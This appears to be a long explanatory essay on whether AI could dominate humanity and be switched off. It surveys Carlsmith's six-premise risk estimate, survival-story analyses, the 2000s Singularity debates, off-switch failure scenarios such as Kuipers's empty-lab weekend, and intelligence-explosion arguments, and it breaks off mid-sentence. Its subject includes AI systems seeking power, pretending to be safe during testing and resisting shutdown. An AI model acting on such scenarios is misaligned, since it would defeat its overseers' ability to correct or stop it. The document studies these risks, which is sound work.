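# Could machine intelligence come to dominate humanity, and could we switch it off?

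## What the claim says

The claim that machine intelligence could come to dominate humanity means that artificial intelligence (AI) may become capable enough to gain the final say over human affairs, and that people might then be unable to take it back. Some philosophers and computer scientists consider this one of the most serious dangers of the century, while others think the claim is based on a misunderstanding of what machines are. The best-known reply is that people can switch a dangerous machine off. Both the claim and the reply have several versions, so two people who seem to disagree may have different ones in mind.

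### The terms

Machine intelligence means the ability of an artificial system to plan, learn, deduce, communicate, remember and so on. This loose usage follows Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Intelligence in this sense has many dimensions, so a system can be far ahead of people on one and behind them on another. Carlsmith thinks comparison is still possible, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though the quality of a house has many dimensions too.

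An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction between steps. For example, an agent told to arrange a trip might compare flights, pay for one and find another when the airline cancels. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The claim about domination does not strictly depend on superintelligence, since a system could be dangerous by excelling only at the tasks that bring power.

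Engineers train present AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They write a program that sets up a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. To train a language model, the program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually add a later stage in which people compare two of the model's answers, and the program shifts the weights towards the kind of answer people preferred.

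Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, which matters to anyone hoping to switch it off. The file contains no line stating the model's goals that an engineer could read or edit. Carlsmith describes developers as searching for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives.

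### Three meanings of "dominate"

In the version familiar from films, one system seizes control of human affairs against human wishes and rules the world. Bostrom calls a scenario with a single dominant power "unipolar".

Many AI systems could together take control from humanity without any one of them ruling the rest. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to the planet even though no single person or institution governs it. Humans could end up in the same position among many AI systems of comparable strength that compete and bargain with one another. He thinks the human position looks "tenuous" once nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in ways nobody intended and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth.

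In gradual disempowerment, people hand over one function after another to AI, perhaps for a sensible reason each time, until they have lost control without any seizure of power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a related idea. It contrasts a "decisive" path, an open AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI-induced damage to economic and political structures builds up until some trigger brings irreversible collapse. The accumulative path only partly overlaps with gradual disempowerment, because it ends in collapse, whereas a disempowered humanity might go on living in some comfort.

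How bad domination would be is a separate question from whether it happens, and estimates of "doom" often cover something narrower than loss of control. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices) and loss of control (AI systems hold political power but may leave people much freedom in their personal lives). Its definition of existential risk excludes mere loss of control, so its figures would count machine rule over contented people as survival, though this is plainly domination.

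### "Could" and "will"

The claim that machines could dominate humanity means that some believable course of events leads there. The claim that they will is stronger, because it predicts that events will take that course. Separating ability, inclination and opportunity makes the difference easier to see. A night guard at a bank has the ability to rob it and an opportunity every evening, so the bank relies on his having no inclination. A prisoner may be inclined to rob the same bank but have no opportunity.

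Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans very well, but its model of the world covers only the game, so its skill is no evidence about whether a machine would want power over people. The main argument that capable machines would want such power is instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation.

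Short statements of the case tend not to separate inclination, ability and opportunity. One argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* goes roughly as follows: humans will build AI systems that pursue goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems highly competent, "and so" the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals. Inclination and ability have their own steps, but opportunity is left implicit in the "and so", which is where most of the replies about human control would apply.

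### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's version is longer and has separate steps for opportunity. It concerns what he calls APS systems. These systems have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that their model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

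The argument asks what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
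| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for cases of AI power-seeking that do not fit the premises exactly.

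Carlsmith puts 20% against premise 2 mostly because collections of specialised programs, none of them planning in the relevant sense, may do the work people want done. He gives premise 3 only 40% because it makes a comparison. He expects a perfectly safe APS system to be very hard to build, but he is much less sure about a system that merely behaves well in the situations it meets. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they succeed in pretending to be safe. Premise 4 would require the world to have responded badly to earlier, smaller accidents. Premise 5 is a further leap, because a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and the world recovers from losses of that order.

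The fifth line of the table is the one relevant to the question of domination. Premise 6 is a value judgment about whether losing control would be a disaster. Someone who thought machines would govern well could reject premise 6 and still accept that they would govern.

In a note dated May 2022, Carlsmith reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not give new figures for the separate premises, so the note does not show which of them he had come to find more likely.

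### What multiplying can hide

Small changes in the values assigned to the premises can change the result a lot. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and offers them mainly so people can see where they disagree.

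The method can also mislead. To estimate a conditional probability, people must suppose that everything earlier in the list has already happened, and they do this badly. Judging premise 5 means imagining a world that built these machines, deployed them despite the warnings, and has already lost a trillion dollars to them. Such a world is probably not good at stopping them. Anyone who instead pictures today's institutions facing the problem for the first time will pick too low a number.

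Each extra premise lowers the total probability whatever the facts are, because people hesitate to put 98% on anything. Ten premises at 90% each come to only 35%. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a poor test, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer premises can also distort the estimate, because people can overlook that several things all have to go wrong for a single broad premise to hold.

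The conclusion could still be true if a premise is false. Someone without strong incentives might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, though this holds only if the six probabilities are sound.

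*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the report's framing, which the reviewer thinks lowers everyone's estimates of the risk. The report asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review compares this criticism to an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who would rather describe the danger as a set of alternative ways to fail than as a series of conditions that must all hold.

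However, Carlsmith has some doubt about the whole picture because it strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and such detailed visions of the future have usually been wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues instead consider how humanity might survive. Their argument for the danger has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen. The last column of the table shows these four alongside Carlsmith's list.

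| Survival story | What happens | Premise it denies | Nearest point in Carlsmith's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | AI becomes extremely powerful | 1 |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | 2, or the deployment that 4 assumes |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy us | Powerful AI destroys humanity | 3 and 4 |
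| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable the systems that would | Powerful AI destroys humanity | 5 |

Asking how humanity would survive, rather than how AI would destroy it, shifts the burden of proof. A sceptic can usually find a weak link in a story of destruction, but explaining survival means defending a specific account, and the paper finds problems with each option. Even if AI reached a technical plateau, it argues, millions of systems of merely human ability could be dangerous if they were in charge of much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would have to hold worldwide for a very long time, even though each competitor would gain by breaking it. Systems indifferent to humans would count as aligned in the paper's sense, but even they might compete with people for resources or resist control. Oversight depends on fallible people and devices, including a shutdown button,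 and small chances of failure add up over thousands of years.

Humanity is lost only if all four layers fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier layers have already failed. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. At 10% each, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is one in ten thousand. These last two estimates differ ninefold on each layer's chance of failure, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. The authors think their objections rule out the most optimistic estimate, and they defend a figure of at least 5% with a simpler calculation. If there is an 80% chance that one plateau or the other saves us, keeping the total risk under 5% requires alignment or oversight to succeed more than three times out of four when both plateaus fail.

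The philosopher Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objected that the list omits worlds with many superhuman systems, where friendly ones might hold hostile ones in check. Any omitted way of surviving makes the estimate too high, so Dung treats the survival method as giving an upper bound and arguments like Carlsmith's as giving a lower one, and proposes combining them. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted the extra story and, in principle, the upper bound, but doubted that the overestimate is large. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, by contrast, argues that for someone with no idea how likely each layer is to hold, the chance of destruction is higher than it first appears because the layers depend on one another.

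Dung's proposal is sensible, but the two published figures cannot serve as the ends of a range because they cover different outcomes and periods, and they are close only by coincidence. Carlsmith's 5% is for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The 6.25% is an illustration covering a few thousand years, and it includes destruction by people who misuse AI.

### The replies that humans will keep control

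Most people who expect humans to stay in charge give one of a few direct replies, each to a particular part of the case, rather than arguing by assigning probabilities.

One objection is that machines have no will. A system might be intelligent but want nothing. It would then have no inclination to dominate anyone, and premise 4 would fail. Another objection is that we choose machines' goals and will build them to serve us. This denies premise 3, but training shapes goals only indirectly.

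A third reply, to which Carlsmith gives a good deal of weight, is that we will correct them as we go. Early failures would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties, much as accidents held back nuclear power and ethical objections held back human cloning. Premise 5 would then fail even if premise 4 were true. He thinks correction could fall short if capabilities rise faster than institutions can learn, if safe systems cost so much more that careful developers lose out to careless ones, or if a system behaves well for years because open defiance would not yet benefit it.

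The last reply, that we can switch the machines off, also implies that premise 5 is false. It is the simplest form of the oversight survival story, and it depends on people noticing the danger while the switch still works.

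## How the question was argued in public around 2006

Between 2000 and 2007, the question of whether machines might come to dominate humanity reached a general audience through a worried engineer's magazine article, an enthusiastic engineer's best-selling book, and two public conferences. Participants had no language models to examine. They reasoned from trends in computing power, from evolution, from the history of nuclear weapons and quite often from films. They already offered most of the reassurances used today, though they hardly mentioned the simplest in their writing, that people can pull the plug.

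### Joy's warning

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article by Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) traced his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was saying that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle objected that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction. He now expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for human-level machines.

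Joy's argument depends mostly on copying. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might copy itself. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and guarded information, whereas the new technologies would require little besides knowledge, so a small group or a laboratory accident could do enormous damage. Robots were one of Joy's three dangers, alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), and he wrote less about what a robot would want than about how fast it could multiply. But he took from the roboticist Hans Moravec the idea that robots could displace people without attacking them. Robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would raise prices beyond what people could afford, displacing them much as northern mammals displaced South America's marsupials once a land bridge joined the continents.

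Joy rejected the idea of building defences because they might themselves be dangerous. A protective swarm of tiny machines, for instance, might malfunction and attack the living world it was meant to guard. He preferred "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international treaty. He admitted that products companies sell everywhere would be harder to police than weapons from government laboratories.

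Critics mostly attacked the forecasting. Brown and Duguid compared Joy's article with the predictions of the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a small nuclear generator in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange printed in *Technology Review*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that Joy had relied on reason alone, an inadequate guide to the future. These objections are equally good reasons to distrust Joy's dates and any confident forecast that machines will stay harmless.

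### What "singularity" meant

By 2006 people usually discussed these questions under the word "singularity". In physics, a black hole has a singularity at its centre and a horizon around it that outside observers cannot see past. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the image to technology because he found he could not write convincingly about a future with minds far above the human level. According to *Is the singularity near?*, a post on the blog Science and Reason, he predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era" would end shortly after.

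The word "singularity" covered at least three ideas, which Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished at a conference in 2007. He was a cofounder of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted to ensure that AI would benefit people. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on the talk for *Reason* magazine. Vinge's school holds that the future beyond a certain point is unpredictable. Kurzweil's school holds that progress accelerates along curves that a forecaster can extend and put dates on. The third school expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly become more capable as they design better AI systems. Yudkowsky traced this last idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, and thought the three ideas supported one another, though none required the others.

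The three views have different consequences for human control. If nobody can see past the horizon, nobody can say with confidence whether people will keep control. Society has decades to prepare if Kurzweil's curves hold, but an intelligence explosion might leave it only a few days.

Kurzweil set out his version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and the magazine *The Futurist* published a debate about it in its March–April 2006 issue. *The Singularity and Human Destiny* (Tucker, 2006) introduced an article by Kurzweil and replies from invited commentators. In his article, Kurzweil estimated that a human brain can perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and all human brains together about 10²⁶. He expected machine intelligence to be far ahead by the mid-2040s, because the capacity of machines grows exponentially while that of human brains barely changes. He predicted that "strong AI", his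 term for computer thinking that exceeds human thinking, would arrive in 2029.

Kurzweil knew that fast hardware would not be intelligent without the right program. He predicted that microscopic robots would scan human brains in enough detail for engineers to copy how the brains work. His argument that AI would be safe also depended on this plan.

### The summit at Stanford

The Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, was free and had around 1,800 seats, according to Upcoming's event listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006). Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, circulated the organisers' press release, which lists questions for nine of the speakers. The question for Kurzweil was whether the change would be gradual or rapid, and how humans would "stay in control". The question for the novelist Cory Doctorow was whether technology would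 serve us or control us.

Nick Bostrom's question was whether superintelligence would help reduce existential risks, such as the risk of war with advanced nanotechnology. According to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, his talk had the broader title "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks". Yudkowsky spoke on the human importance of the intelligence explosion, and his question was how to shape it for humanity's benefit. The title of Kurzweil's talk included the first half of his question but omitted the half about control.

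The best-known sceptic on the programme was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He asked how likely it was that a vast network of "superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. He had already published philosophical reservations about the idea, and he called his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". A blogger in the audience, who wrote Science and Reason, counted him among the less hostile sceptics and thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. This is a weaker position than denial, since the scenario might be correct even if nobody had yet argued for it properly. The blogger agreed with Hofstadter, and rated Kurzweil as more rigorous than most of the other speakers but found little science in the ideas.

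Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, hardly mentioned the singularity. He talked about Stanley, the driverless car that had won a robot race for his team in 2005, and the blogger thought it fairly represented the state of the art. Stanley was far less advanced than a network of superminds, and the audience had little besides Kurzweil's curves to suggest how one could lead to the other.

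The *San Francisco Chronicle* previewed the event in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. It opened by asking whether technology was about to produce machines that could outsmart their creators, and what would then happen to "mere mortals". It described the singularity as the point when an artificial intelligence can rapidly improve its own programming and becomes too powerful to predict. It also quoted Yudkowsky, who thought the result could be very good, or "very, very bad if we get it wrong". The following year, *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (Abate, 2007) previewed the second summit in the same newspaper and offered readers a choice between *Star Trek*'s kindly android Data and a mob of killer movie machines. That choice makes domination depend on the machine's character. It leaves out a machine that harms people while doing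 an ordinary task, and a society that gives control away.

Governments were also largely missing from the discussion. Three days before the first summit, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained that no speaker seemed likely to call for regulating intelligent machines. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), he argued for a public movement like the one for consumer safety, and for treaties on intelligent weapons. He said Yudkowsky was contemptuous of regulation and hoped to build a friendly AI before governments could react, a plan Hibbard thought very unlikely to work. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, another speaker, wanted to ban the new technologies. Hibbard thought a ban would give up great benefits, and that no one could persuade every government to agree.

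### "We will merge with the machines"

Kurzweil's main reassurance was that there would be no separate machines to dominate us. He predicted that from about 2030, billions of tiny robots in the bloodstream and brain would link our slow natural connections to fast artificial ones, and people would become more machine than human. He thought we should still call AI human because it would come out of human civilisation and at least partly copy a working human brain.

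Kurzweil thought society could at least try to manage nanotechnology, "but superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled". In his book, as Hibbard quotes it, he rules out any purely technical safeguard because a greater intelligence will always get round measures that a lesser one devised. He nevertheless wrote that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us", so his case for safety rests entirely on the merger.

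Joy doubted that anyone would survive merging with machines, which would make the merger one way humanity could lose. He argued that a robotic existence would probably be so unlike a human one that people who downloaded themselves into machines would lose their humanity.

Hibbard granted that the merged beings might keep human values, but he was not reassured, because some people's values have made others miserable. If a few people became far more intelligent than the rest and kept their competitive instincts, the majority could end up in a society they did not want. According to Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil thought that people who refused to merge with machines would hardly notice the change, except that machine intelligence would seem to be their "transcendent servants". But if people could not control these machines, they could not make them keep serving.

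Many people might not want to join the future Kurzweil described. In *Techno-Utopia and Human Values* (2006), a reply to Kurzweil in *The Futurist*, the sociologist Richard Eckersley wrote that when he asked audiences whether this future inspired them, almost no one said yes. In his surveys, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in technical fixes of the kind Kurzweil favoured. Kurzweil answered in *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley* (2006) that Eckersley idealised the past, when there were no antibiotics and an infection could ruin a family. That may be a good defence of technology in general, but it doesn't support a theory of safety that requires people to join.

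The merger would also have to happen by the time strong AI arrived. Kurzweil expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, strong AI in 2029 and the robots in our brains at about the same time. If AI came even ten years before the merger, people would spend that decade with uncontrollable machines that were not yet "us".

### "They will carry our values"

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, thought AI probably would come first. In a reply in *The Futurist*, he wrote that Kurzweil "finesses the issue of runaway AI" by supposing that engineers will pattern machines after human brains, with human morals built in. Hall agreed that this would be prudent. However, companies already used large decision-support programs whose methods no manager understood, and he saw only a short step from there to a program that made more profitable decisions than the managers did. Powerful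 AI developed this way wouldn't be copied from a brain, so it wouldn't come with human morals. Hall believed that the hardware was already available, though expensive, and that programs able to learn for themselves could easily arrive within a decade.

Yudkowsky made a more general case against guessing at a machine's values. His chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) was already circulating as a draft in 2006. In the August draft, he argued that people predict other minds by imagining themselves in the same position. This works on other humans, who share nearly all our mental machinery, but there is no reason to expect it to work on a machine. He cited a psychology experiment in which people heard stories about a computer, "Uncomp", with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, and still pictured it in strongly human terms.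 Possible minds vary so much, he wrote, that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

It follows that "AIs will attack us" and "AIs will be kind" are both unfounded as claims about all AIs. Yudkowsky called the usual mistake the fallacy of the giant cheesecake. The example argument is that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could make them the size of cities. This leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to make them. He found the same gap in the claims that we shouldn't build AI because it could wipe out humanity and that we should because it could save millions of lives.

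Yudkowsky proposed that engineers should choose a particular design that they had good reason to expect would have good effects, a project he called Friendly AI. People often told him this was impossible, because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He answered that being able to change one's motives is different from wanting to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, since he now prefers that people not die. This is a good reply to the claim that a well-designed machine would inevitably turn on us, but it doesn't help engineers design one. A machine with bad goals would also have the same reason to keep them.

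In 2001, Hibbard had proposed building superintelligent machines that recognise and value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky asked in his draft whether such a machine might count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile and fill the galaxy with them. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He argued that the scenario requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face, when recognition software could already pick out individual people on surveillance video.

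Hibbard was right that a recogniser need not stay so crude. But the contradiction he saw disappears if a machine can know the difference between two things without its goal depending on that difference. A lawyer can understand what a tax law was meant to achieve and still look for a loophole.

Even a machine that held the values its makers intended could be a problem. At the 2007 summit Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine that the ancient Greeks had built an AI with their own values. It would surely have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery. Hall therefore wanted machines to have something like a conscience, which can apply moral ideas to new cases, instead of a fixed list of rules, and he wanted their code to be open to inspection. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's remark that corporations are superhuman psychopaths, yet we live with them and are not all dead, and suggested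 that this is partly because outsiders audit their books. Bailey pointed out that governments also fit the description, and that they committed most of the killing of the twentieth century.

### "Human-level AI is a long way off"

Others thought the discussion premature. "This fabled artificial intelligence has never happened", Abate told readers of the *Chronicle*, and he said self-improving computers were decades away. Yudkowsky wrote that, after the field's earlier broken promises, researchers needed some daring to discuss even human-level AI in public, and those who did were tempted to go no further. But he saw no reason why progress should stop at exactly the human level.

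At the 2007 summit, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, said that world output had grown by a steady 1.6% a year over the past century, and that neither output nor life expectancy showed any sign of accelerating. Kurzweil replied that his curves were mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't capture how much products improve. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, while a vastly more capable iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. Norvig's figures are a good objection to the idea that everything is speeding up, but they are weak evidence against fast progress in AI, which can draw on cheap computing while the rest of the economy carries on as before.

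The optimists had no better evidence. Peter Voss, who ran a company trying to build general AI, told the same audience that this would almost certainly take less than ten years and quite likely less than five. Even if a forecast of a long delay were correct, that would only mean people had time to prepare.

### Consciousness and rights

On 30 November 2006, Kurzweil debated the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter at MIT. According to KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), they debated whether people could build conscious machines or only "super-intelligent robotic 'zombies'". Searle had raised the same point in the hotel bar. The answer matters a great deal for whether a machine can suffer or whether a copy of a person is still that person, but much less for control, because a superintelligent zombie could plan and act as effectively as a conscious machine.

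In December 2006 the British government released 246 short papers on issues that might arise by 2056. One of them, little over 700 words long (Winfield, *The Rights of Robot*, 2007), suggested that if robots gained artificial intelligence, people might call for them to have human rights. The Register (2006) reported that robots would vote, pay income tax and do military service, and Slice of SciFi (2006), reposting a story from *USA Today*, added housing and "robo-health care". The paper gave no estimate of how likely any of this was and put the issue at least twenty years off. Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that the aim was to stimulate debate and that the government was "not in the business of predicting the future" (quoted in Azara Blog, *More pointless "research" looking into the future*, 2006). Rights bear on domination because people who gave robots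 the vote would be giving them political power, and a robot with a right to life might have a legal objection to being switched off.

### The off switch in these arguments

Joy, Kurzweil, Hall and Hibbard never argue that the off switch is a reason for confidence. Joy's article mentions it only in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who predicted that people would depend on machines too heavily to turn them off. Kurzweil endorsed guidelines calling for a human "override mechanism" in any self-copying device that nanotechnologists released. He asked for nothing similar in AI, which is consistent with his belief that no safeguard could contain a superintelligence.

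The most useful treatment is a one-page note by the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers, *What about the Singularity?* (2006). He imagines that his laboratory builds a human-level AI at noon one Friday and everyone goes off to celebrate without shutting down the computers. If the machine thinks a million times as fast as a person, it has had more than 8,200 years of its own time to decide what to do next when they return 72 hours later. The machine hasn't disabled the off switch or talked anyone out of using it, but nobody is there to press it during the only days when it would help.

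Kuipers wasn't very worried, because he thought the machine would probably go insane from boredom. His note gives no other reason for calm, and boredom is a human trait that a machine might not have. He also allowed that the machine might find ways to amuse and educate itself, and in that case he could not imagine any limits on what it might do.

James Hughes, who directed an institute for the ethics of new technologies, cited the Storm worm at the 2007 summit. This malicious program had by Bailey's account infected more than 50 million computers, and when it detected attempts to thwart it, it flooded their source with traffic. The worm showed that switching off one machine does not stop a program spread over many, and that a program needs very little intelligence to defend itself. But criminals had written Storm to do this, so it is poor evidence about what an intelligent machine would choose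 to do. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving machines would tend to protect themselves whatever their goals.

Readers of the technology site OSNews joked about the question. One wrote, "Your computer is trying to become self-aware, cancel or allow?" and another answered that he would probably press "allow" just to see what happened. Such curiosity is a fair objection to relying on an off switch, because the person in control of it might not want to use it.

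These are all reasons why a switch might fail, and almost no one argued the other side. None of these writers explains who should hold the switch, how that person would know when to use it, or how to build a machine that would accept being stopped. Even Hibbard's call for regulation does not include a legal power to shut a system down. People who expected superintelligence tended to think a switch would be useless against it, and everyone else had no reason to consider one.

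### How the arguments look in 2026

The merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil predicted has not happened. His date for the nanotechnology breakthroughs has passed, and nobody has microscopic robots linking their brain to a computer. His date for strong AI looked eccentric in 2006 but no longer does. This order of events weakens his argument, because capable machines have arrived while people remain entirely biological.

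Hall's reply has held up better than anything else in the *Futurist* debate. Programs that learn for themselves advanced quickly in the decade after he wrote, companies built them for profit, and nobody needed to scan a brain. But he was only partly right about values. Because developers train language models on human writing and preferences, the models learn a great deal about human morals that a program for maximising profits would not. Neither Hall nor Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2006. Whether a model's behaviour depends on this knowledge is a separate question, as it was with the smiley faces.

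Yudkowsky made one important mistake when he compared the early hope that trained neural networks would become intelligent to alchemy, since neural networks turned out to be the method that worked. But in the same passage he warned that researchers might accumulate working methods without any deep understanding of the whole, and then believe on weak grounds that the result would be friendly. Companies now build AI without that understanding, and their critics would say they also have weak grounds for believing it will be friendly.

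Kuipers's weekend scenario needs more correction, because a language model does no thinking when it isn't running and works nowhere near a million times as fast as a person. But an AI agent can carry on with a task while the people responsible for it are asleep, so his worry about the empty laboratory still applies, though at a much lower speed. Joy's worry about copying also still applies, although he mainly had physical robots in mind, because a developer cannot switch off a copy of a model's weights that runs on someone else's computers.

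The image of the singularity has probably done the most to mislead people, because it suggests a date before which nothing has happened and after which nothing can be done. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who moderated the Gelernter debate, called his talk at the 2007 summit "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", and Fox News' *Scientists fear day computers become smarter than humans* quoted his prediction that "we and our world won't be us anymore". What has happened since is closer to a period. Systems have passed human experts at some tasks but still fail at others that people find easy, which leaves time for the regulation and treaties Hibbard wanted, if governments choose to use it.

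## Would greater intelligence bring control?

The fear that intelligent machines will dominate people depends on two claims, that machines can become more intelligent than people and that greater intelligence would give them power over people. Most of the published argument is about the intelligence explosion, which is mainly relevant to the first claim. Someone can reject the explosion and still expect machines to overtake people slowly, or accept it and doubt that a highly intelligent machine in a data centre would control anything.

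### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The explosion argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His "ultraintelligent machine", a superintelligence, surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than any person could, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition when they quote him, though Gizmodo includes it.

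Good took it for granted that each improvement would lead to another one worth having. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, the process levels off not far above where it started. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

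1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each step assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

Chalmers supports the first step by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ought to manage it faster. He supports the next by arguing that engineers will probably reach human level by a method they can extend. With machine learning, for example, they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain into a computer would be an exception, because improving the copy would only make it match the original brain more closely.

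The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than its maker, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

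Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this sort were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person of his time designed nothing of the kind. Chalmers also argued that a large increase in speed would bring some of the effects of an explosion even if intelligence rose only a little.

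He thought it more likely that people or machines would choose not to continue. But when he discussed this with staff and cadets at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has given good evidence for the long period of accelerating growth that the hypothesis would then require. One model he criticises, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaching infinity at 18.

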